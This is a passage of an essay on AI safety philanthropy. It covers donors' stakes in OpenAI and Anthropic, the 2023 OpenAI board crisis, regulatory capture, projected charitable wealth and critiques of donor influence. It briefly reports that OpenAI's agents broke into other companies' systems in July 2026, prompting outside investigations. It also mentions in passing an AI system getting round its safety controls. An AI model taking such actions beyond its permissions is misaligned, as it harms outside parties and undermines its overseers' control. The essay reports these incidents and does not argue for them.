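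It is hard to tell what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy planned to check whether the partnership had made "concrete differences" to OpenAI's activities. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the effective altruism forum, an anonymous commenter wrote that counterfactual influence is "pretty tough" to establish on any board. The discussion also includes a recollection that Sam Altman offered the seat quite casually rather than selling it. If so, friendly relations with OpenAI may have mattered as much as the $30 million in getting the seat.

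Karnofsky's own financial conflict arose after OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and his wife, Daniela Amodei, who worked there, acquired equity in it. She co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year. He has since disclosed that she has significant stakes in both companies.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded, and had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two who voted to fire him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

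More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

There is little evidence that the firing was an attempt by effective altruists to stop dangerous AI, though people often describe it that way. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of two other directors to remove Altman. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the decision attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about safety or the pace of development.

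Nobody has produced evidence that Dustin Moskovitz had any part in Altman's firing or knew about the CSET paper that Altman had complained about. A critic could still find the circumstances suspicious. The paper, co-written by Toner, compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Moskovitz had provided most of CSET's funding and owned shares in Anthropic at the time. During the crisis, the board asked Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined.

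OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares in the company, so they could remove Sam Altman, a chief executive whom investors valued highly, without losing any money. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Some surely signed the threat to leave out of loyalty, but they also had a lot of money at stake. Jaan Tallinn said afterwards that the crisis had shown how fragile voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism were.

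### Moskovitz's and Tallinn's shares in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Moskovitz was another major investor in that round, according to the Washington Examiner. The next year, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX bought about 8% of the company for $500 million. That meant three of the best-known safety donors had money in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold its shares for about $1.3 billion.

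Tallinn has said he invested in AI companies to raise concerns about safety from the inside and to take the place of investors who care less about it. That argument was reasonable when Anthropic was raising $124 million, but it is a poor reason to keep the shares now that the company can raise hundreds of times as much from the public.

Moskovitz gave up his stake in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million. The Examiner writes that he transferred it to his charity. The Associated Press cites a spokesperson who said the couple had moved it to an undisclosed non-profit to avoid personally profiting.

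Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. By November 2026, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. If the non-profit kept all its shares, they would have been worth between $4 billion and $12 billion by then, less any dilution from new shares Anthropic issued. Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, so the stake could pay for at least another year or two of grants at that rate.

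Moving the Anthropic shares to a non-profit is a good answer to the charge that Moskovitz promotes AI rules to get richer. Some conflict remains, because the non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Outsiders also can't check who controls the non-profit or whether it has sold the shares. The couple could clear up much of this uncertainty by naming the non-profit.

Open Philanthropy first funded CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have made that grant to protect Moskovitz's investment in the company. Its two later grants to CSET, however, came in the same year as the investment. The Examiner notes that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip export controls that a former CSET researcher had helped to design. The controls suited Anthropic, but they also suited national security officials who had no stake in the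 company.

### Who would gain from regulation?

Regulatory capture is regulation that ends up serving the firms it is meant to restrain. In 2023 Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system could have this effect because only some companies would be able to meet its requirements. Those companies would probably include OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy.

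If a licence cost $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The larger company might be glad to pay if the expense drove the start-up out of the market.

Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, helped write a paper that suggested licences as one option for the most powerful models. Raji was right that a donor-funded group and the leading companies were both discussing licensing.

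The state bills that these groups later backed required safety plans and incident reports instead of licences, and the main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If complying cost $10 million a year, that would be less than 2% of revenue for any company covered, and a start-up below that threshold would pay nothing. Such a law could still hurt small firms indirectly, for example if a large developer stopped releasing models for others to modify, but it would be an odd way to protect large companies from small ones.

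Most of the large companies also lobbied against strict rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's first bill. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken their AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". This opposition suggests that the companies expected the rules to hurt them more than help them, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a company can oppose a law that would harm its rivals even more.

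Anthropic supported some of the state laws after winning changes, and has helped pay for Public First Action's campaign for AI safeguards. But it also drafted a federal bill, leaked in October 2026, that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger in some ways than another proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. Because so much state law would be lost, he did not think the bill clearly better than passing nothing. Drafting a national law to replace state laws the company doesn't control is much closer to what people usually mean by capture. Still, Anthropic may sincerely think its version is safer, and a single national rule would be simpler for smaller firms to follow.

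Senator Ted Cruz was harsher than Raji. In 2024, he accused large AI companies of using government fellows to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda". The blogger Scott Alexander calls all such stories about corporate motives false. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

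That is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, which makes Cruz's version hard to believe. But it doesn't rebut Raji's argument, which was about the effects of a licensing system rather than the motives behind it. Such a system could still leave three companies in charge of the industry, even if everybody supported it out of sincere fear.

### Where the $37 billion a year comes from

Past grants from safety donors are small compared with what may be coming. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much philanthropic money OpenAI and Anthropic had created. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three sources:

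- The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that is about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, the promise is worth about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds more to match them. Ransohoff put the total at $60 billion.

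Together they come to $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it each year, they will give away

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

which is roughly four Gates Foundations. Ransohoff thought the figure could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15% a year.

Anthropic has since listed its shares, pricing them at $83 on 18 November and raising a record $81.3 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Anthropic had also put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which Ransohoff could not have counted in May. The table updates the estimate to the $83 listing price but keeps OpenAI at its May valuation.

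| Source | May 2026 | At Anthropic's listing price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | $60 billion | $66 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | – | $70 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $468 billion |

At 10% a year, the new total would produce about $47 billion.

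The pledged wealth is still held in shares, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares, and many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The value of the pledges can also change quickly. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' stock at $99 billion in late October. At the listing price less than four weeks later, the same pledge was worth about 40% more.

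The 10% rate is the least certain part of the estimate. Ransohoff considers it conservative, because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later, pay out 20% to 25%. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich objects that no law requires a donor-advised fund to pay out anything, and that the firms managing the money earn fees for as long as it stays there. He also says that even in earlier booms, wealthy people tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year. That is probably a share of their whole fortunes, so it isn't directly comparable with 10% of money already set aside for charity.

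At the 5% legal minimum for private foundations, $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion in spending a year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of its assets. $37 billion therefore looks much too high for the next year or two, though donors could reach it later if the companies keep their value.

Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. But if donors spent 5% of $37 billion on it, that would be $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice Coefficient Giving's forecast for all its AI work in 2026.

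### If the share price falls

After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, which tests AI models.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that the next wave of money for investigating AI companies will come from shares in those same companies. If AI shares crash, funding for these investigations will shrink just as the case for them gets stronger. Donors will also own shares that could lose value if the people they fund find something alarming.

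The sums are already volatile. Journalists at TechCrunch valued Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, at $156 billion on 19 November. Canelakes calculated that the commitments had lost $12 billion in value by the close of trading on 23 November. That loss is at least eight times the total donors had spent on AI risk by the end of 2025.

Funding has also been cut before. When technology shares fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned giving to GiveWell's recommended charities that year from $500 million to $350 million.

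Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Semafor that philanthropy should pay for this work because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". He added that the specialists donors support now could later work for regulators. This is a good case for using donations until governments are ready, but not for taking them from the companies' shareholders. American banks pay compulsory fees to the federal agency that examines them, and can't withdraw the money if they dislike what it finds. AI companies could fund their examiners in the same way.

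Berger also said that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Most of its money so far has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Berger told Asterisk's audience he expected new AI donors to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time. He has an obvious reason to play down the connection, and Asterisk discloses that it gets funding from Coefficient Giving. But his expectation seems reasonable, because about half the money in Ransohoff's estimate belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions.

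Meta, which owns Facebook, is an AI company and opposed California's first AI safety bill. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill, although Moskovitz's money had helped fund the centre. This suggests that a donor's shares don't always determine what grantees support.

Donors can also reduce the risk by selling their shares once the rules allow it and holding the proceeds in safer investments. They can pay for several years of work in advance, since a fall in the share price doesn't affect money a grantee already has.

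The OpenAI Foundation can't solve the problem as easily. Its 26% stake in OpenAI gives it some power over the company, and it would lose that power by selling. Inside Philanthropy notes that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company, which the foundation is supposed to hold to its mission. To do that, these directors would have to criticise their own decisions, which might reduce their charity's assets.

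### Too close to the companies?

People, as well as money, move between the funders and the companies. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes making the same move after almost seven years, to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. An employee who believes that AI could be catastrophic may do more good inside the company than outside it. But a grantmaker who might want a job at Anthropic, or has friends there, has a reason to treat the company leniently even if they own no shares.

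Williams (2026) takes this concern further in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, an essay published that November in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Williams argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to restrain them and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead.

The marriages, jobs and shares make the claim about closeness hard to dispute. It is less clear whether this closeness makes the movement unable to restrain the companies. Toner and McCauley helped fire the head of OpenAI, and Encode, which Tallinn's fund supports, sponsored a bill that Anthropic wanted to weaken. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account of the coming donations, reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July 2026 slowdown letter, although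 many of them were about to become rich from their shares.

However, signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and the employees were asking the government to slow every company at once, so their own employers would not have fallen behind rivals. A harder test of Williams's claim would be whether safety donors support a rule that Anthropic opposes and that would clearly reduce its share price. Few have faced that choice since the company listed its shares.

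Safety donors helped to build the Center for AI Safety, which launched the magazine AI Frontiers and is now publishing the case against relying on their movement.

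## The case against letting a few donors set the agenda, and the replies

Even if no safety donor owned AI shares, a few rich people would still decide which questions about AI get studied and debated. Some political philosophers call this undemocratic, and some researchers think it distorts beliefs in their field. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres go further and trace the donors' ideas to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

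### Public power without a vote

American taxpayers help pay for donors' choices. Suppose somebody in the top tax bracket owns $1 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing. Selling them would leave about $762,000 after capital gains tax. Giving them to charity can save about $350,000 in income tax. The gift therefore costs the donor about $412,000 and the government about $588,000, but the donor alone chooses the cause. Billionaires often save a smaller proportion, because the law limits each year's deduction to a share of their income.

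Reich, in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, calls foundations "institutional oddities". They receive generous tax subsidies, can follow a donor's wishes forever and answer to almost nobody. Voters can remove a senator and customers can leave a company, but neither group can do much about a foundation it dislikes. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* quotes him as saying, "Foundations are plutocratic. We should not pretend otherwise."

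Two other philosophers make arguments that don't depend on tax. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that a gift can help people and still put them in an unequal relationship with a donor who decides what is good for them. In *The Tyranny of Generosity*, Theodore Lechterman argues that citizens ought to settle some matters together, and that a donor who settles one privately takes the decision away from everyone else, even if the choice is wise. Both arguments also apply to super PAC gifts, such as Marc Andreessen's to Leading the Future. The complaint about subsidies doesn't, because those gifts aren't tax-deductible.

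Reich nevertheless argues that foundations can support democracy, and he gives two reasons in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The "pluralism argument" is that foundations stop the government from having the only say over what counts as a public good. The "discovery argument" is that they can take risks over a longer period than companies or politicians can. According to CSIP's *Just Giving*, a review of his later book, Reich also wants foundations to promote justice between generations.

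AI safety in 2015 fits the discovery argument very well. Politicians would have gained no votes by funding work that might not matter for decades, and companies had little reason to look for evidence that their own products were dangerous. But PhiLab (2018), reviewing Reich's argument, notes that most foundations tend to avoid risk and do less discovery than they could.

The pluralism argument fits less well, because Coefficient Giving supplies most of the outside money for AI safety. Its grants add a view that the government might have ignored, but little variety within the field. Competition from accelerationist donors adds some variety, but only among the views of very rich people.

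Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a reply to Reich, raises the worry that the discovery argument "either proves too little or too much". It could prove too much here if donors used it to justify everything they fund. Paying researchers to find out whether AI models deceive people is an experiment, but paying for a senator's adviser or a campaign video usually isn't, especially when nobody plans to measure the result. An experiment should also end, and elected governments should then decide whether to adopt what worked. Britain's AI Security Institute is a good example, since it employs people trained with donors' money but answers to ministers.

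The democratic argument therefore doesn't show that safety donors were wrong to fund early research. It is much more convincing as an argument against spending meant to influence legislators or elections directly, by either camp.

### What grantees are afraid to say

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted a critique of their own field. A revised version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines the beliefs that people should use technology to become something better than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters most.

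Few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the belief about total well-being. Yet these values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Nick Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". A billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

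They also affect policy. Cremer and Kemp criticize Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for recommending research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. They suspect that researchers rarely consider stopping because they think it is impossible or badly want the technology. This criticism applied better in 2021 than it does in 2026, when many people in AI safety want a slowdown.

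Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes that safety donors had supported. Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to Cremer's, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* quotes Cremer as writing that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of their paper. By Cremer's account, senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer added that the two of them did not know whether this fear was justified.

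A funder can discourage criticism without meaning to. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that publishing a critical paper will cost her a $300,000 grant. Her expected cost is $15,000, while most of the benefit goes to other people. She has this reason to keep quiet even if the funder would have welcomed the paper.

Silence matters because people who share an outlook tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 20%. Three like-minded experts estimate it at 28%, 30% and 32%, so their average is ten points too high. Three people with very different outlooks estimate it at 4%, 7% and 52%. Each is further from the truth than any of the experts, but their average is 21%. Cremer and Kemp rely on a more elaborate version of this idea by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group solves problems better than a group of the best individuals.

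The example works only because some guesses are too high and others too low. Three people who knew nothing about the disaster could easily all guess too low. A funder should therefore want informed people who disagree, which is harder to arrange than a mixture of backgrounds. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has also criticised Hong and Page's theorem as trivial.

Some people in AI safety allege that Open Philanthropy avoided policy groups even slightly to the right of centre because Dustin Moskovitz supports the Democrats and did not want to be associated with such groups. If so, groups hoping for a grant had a reason to avoid conservative allies. Defenders point to the Horizon fellowship, which works with both parties. Critics answer that the funder accepts a carefully bipartisan programme but would not accept an openly conservative one.

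Horizon's placements disprove the claim that the funder wanted nothing to do with Republicans, but they can't settle the narrower claim. Coefficient Giving's published grants show who received money, but not who was turned down or never applied. If the allegation is true, the funder made a serious mistake, because safety groups had too few conservative allies when Trump's officials began attacking them.

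William MacAskill replied to Cremer by offering to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* argues that such promises are doubtful because deep critiques rarely get funded and grantmakers have very similar backgrounds and opinions. *How democratic is effective altruism really*, by a writer who used to be closely involved in the movement, likewise describes growing reliance on large donors and resistance to dissent.

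Some grantees criticise the field that their funders support, as Transformer has. But a list of published critiques leaves out researchers who decided to keep quiet. Cremer's account is credible evidence of fear, though there is no comparable evidence that a funder has punished anyone. The argument about knowledge is still the most worrying of the three for AI safety itself, because fear alone can stop researchers from pointing out a mistake.

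### The TESCREAL paper

In 2024, Gebru and Torres published a paper in First Monday on why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. They gave the answer an ungainly name, TESCREAL, for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that seeks limitless growth.
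- Singularitarianism, the expectation that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform everything.
- Cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and remaking the universe.
- Rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

Their historical argument starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In 1957, the biologist Julian Huxley used the name "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. He became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper, continues this history through the Extropy Institute, founded in 1988, and the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded in 1998.

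Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports that they quote offensive statements by leading figures and criticise the community's preoccupation with IQ. Messages on an Extropian mailing list in 1996 ranked races by intelligence, and Bostrom apologised in 2023 for an email he had sent to the list. Cremer has described an internal scoring system at an effective altruist organisation that deducted points from a candidate with a normal IQ of 100.

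Jaiswal notes that the paper names Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Andreessen among the rich people who hold these beliefs or share the vision behind them. Jaiswal also reports that these and other current or former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That is far more than all the grants for AI safety, so the total probably includes investments in AI companies.

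In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours could spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Torres goes further, in a quotation on the page for DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, and calls the visions of effective altruists and effective accelerationists "more or less identical".

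Moskovitz's and Andreessen's camps may have nearly identical views about the far future, but in 2026 they spent tens of millions of dollars backing different candidates for Congress. A theory that groups the two men together can explain why so many rich people talk about superintelligence, but not who paid for which side of an AI bill.

Brennan also objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. The history of effective altruism supports this point. The movement began with a focus on global poverty and became connected with transhumanism later, so the two have separate origins. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* similarly argues that longtermism doesn't require transhumanism, space travel or total utilitarianism. But Cremer and Kemp think the case for strong longtermism without utilitarianism is weak so far.

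Some academic writers use the term TESCREAL more carefully. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) uses it for "distinct but overlapping communities". *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the paper to argue that the future these groups imagine for humanity leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

A more basic objection is that the origins of an idea don't show whether it is true, and assuming they do is called the genetic fallacy. *Against TESCREALISM* jokes that, by the same reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be one too. This objection answers the argument from Huxley, but not the evidence about recent attitudes, which would matter if those attitudes affected what donors funded. The grants are mixed evidence on whether they did. Effective altruists have neglected algorithmic discrimination, but they have also spent billions of dollars mainly on poor people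 in Africa, which is hard to explain as contempt for those people.

The best argument in the paper is about testing, and it doesn't depend on the history. Engineers normally test a product against the job it is meant to do. A system meant to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for it. Meta launched a model called Galactica in 2022 to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build AI for specific purposes. Government institutes can test general models for particular dangers, such as helping to make weapons, but most uses remain untested. Many safety researchers would agree with this argument without the accusation of eugenics.

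### Does it matter who paid?

In reply to all three critiques, safety donors and their grantees argue that paying for an idea doesn't make it false, and that somebody had to pay because governments were ignoring the danger.

The reply about truth is correct, and it is strongest against the TESCREAL critique. It also applies to the critics' own work. Brennan's essay appeared in Asterisk, which gets money from Coefficient Giving, but that doesn't make the essay's arguments any worse. Gyauch-Lewis may be right that effective altruism gave rich people a flattering excuse for their wealth, but AI could still be dangerous.

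However, funding affects how much evidence a headcount of experts provides. Suppose a legislator thinks the share of AI experts who favour licensing is equally likely to be 80% or 50%. She hears from four experts, and all four favour it. If they are a random sample, this had a 41% chance of happening if the true share is 80%, but only a 6% chance if it is 50%, so she should now be about 87% confident that the share is 80%.

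A policymaker who is 50% confident that AI licensing is a good idea might hear four experts endorse it. If a donor chose them because they favour licensing, she would have heard the same thing whether or not it was a good idea, so her confidence should stay at 50%, even if all four are sincere. But if one of them explains how an AI system got round its safety controls, she can check that explanation regardless of who funded it.

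The claim about neglect is true of the early years. In October 2016, the Obama administration's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, which left legislators with fewer experts to consult.

Governments were paying attention to AI by 2023, so donors now have a weaker case for saying they fund work that officials neglect. Trump has heard the warnings and calls them a hoax. Donors who fund his opponents on AI are trying to persuade an elected government to change its position. Charities and campaigners do this all the time and have every right to, but the defence now rests on free speech rather than on finding a problem others had missed. Free speech doesn't explain why Moskovitz or Andreessen should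 have so much more say than anyone else.

### Remedies and what they would cost

Disclosure would help the legislator decide how much weight to give her four experts. Congress could require every witness, and every fellow paid by an outside group, to name any funder who gave their organisation more than, say, $10,000. The rule would have to cover the original donors, because some, including many of Horizon's, give through intermediaries. The House would also need to start asking who pays its fellows.

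The main harm from disclosure would fall on donors with unpopular opinions. In 1958, the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list, because exposure could put members in danger. A small donor to AI safety might reasonably fear exposure now that the Pentagon attacks effective altruism by name. Requiring disclosure only for large donations would protect most such people while still revealing the billionaires.

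Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. It is useful for a senator to know who pays an adviser, but knowing won't cancel out the adviser's influence.

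**Limits on outside-paid staff** would address that influence more directly. But a complete ban would also end the older science fellowships, and offices might turn to lobbyists for the missing expertise. It would be better for Congress to pay the fellows itself. Open Philanthropy budgeted $191,000 per fellow for its first class. At that rate, 50 AI fellows would cost about $9.6 million, slightly less than the maximum Congress approved in January 2026 to expand the government's AI testing centre. Congress would then choose the fellows, which risks patronage, but voters could at least hold its members responsible.

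**More funders** would make researchers less afraid of losing any one of them. In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Much of the money will go to people who study AI's present harms, so it will do more to balance the public debate than to give safety researchers another source of grants.

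Reducing Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding from 60% to 30% without cutting its grants would require other funders to give three and a half times as much, or $140 for every $40 they give now. People made rich by Anthropic and OpenAI could easily provide that, though they may share many friends and opinions with existing donors. New foundations are also no more accountable than old ones. Omidyar Network, a member of Humanity AI, spends the fortune of eBay's founder.

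Cremer has suggested giving ordinary effective altruists more say over grants. Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast that interviewed Cremer and Kemp, links to a reply that states the obvious difficulty in its title, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Donors who dislike the new arrangements can leave. Even if they stayed, power would pass from a few rich people to a few thousand people who mostly think alike.

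Public research money would better answer the democratic complaint, because elected politicians set the budget. It would cost taxpayers more, and reviewers tend to prefer safe projects to unusual ones. A field that relied on US government money in 2026 would also depend on a president who dismisses its warnings. Researchers are safer with both public and private money. Funders of either kind could choose at random among proposals that pass a quality check, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does for some grants. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing a grant because they had criticized a funder.

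Cremer and Kemp favour **citizens' assemblies** as the remedy. A government selects ordinary people by lot, pays them to hear evidence over several weekends and asks for recommendations. This would show what people want after thinking about a question, which neither polls nor donors can do very well. France's assembly on climate change, with 150 members, cost more than €5 million and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some, and others were much weaker by the time they became law.

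Even a random assembly of 150 people can differ from the public by about eight percentage points, and people who agree to give up their weekends aren't a random sample. Someone also has to choose the witnesses, and if most of the available experts on AI risk have worked for organisations with the same funder, the assembly will hear from those experts too.

Accelerationists have more reason than safety donors to dislike the idea of a citizens' assembly. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that many people think the public is too cautious about nuclear power. Andreessen would call that kind of caution the mistake to avoid with AI. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so an assembly might well recommend slowing it down without any prompting from donors.
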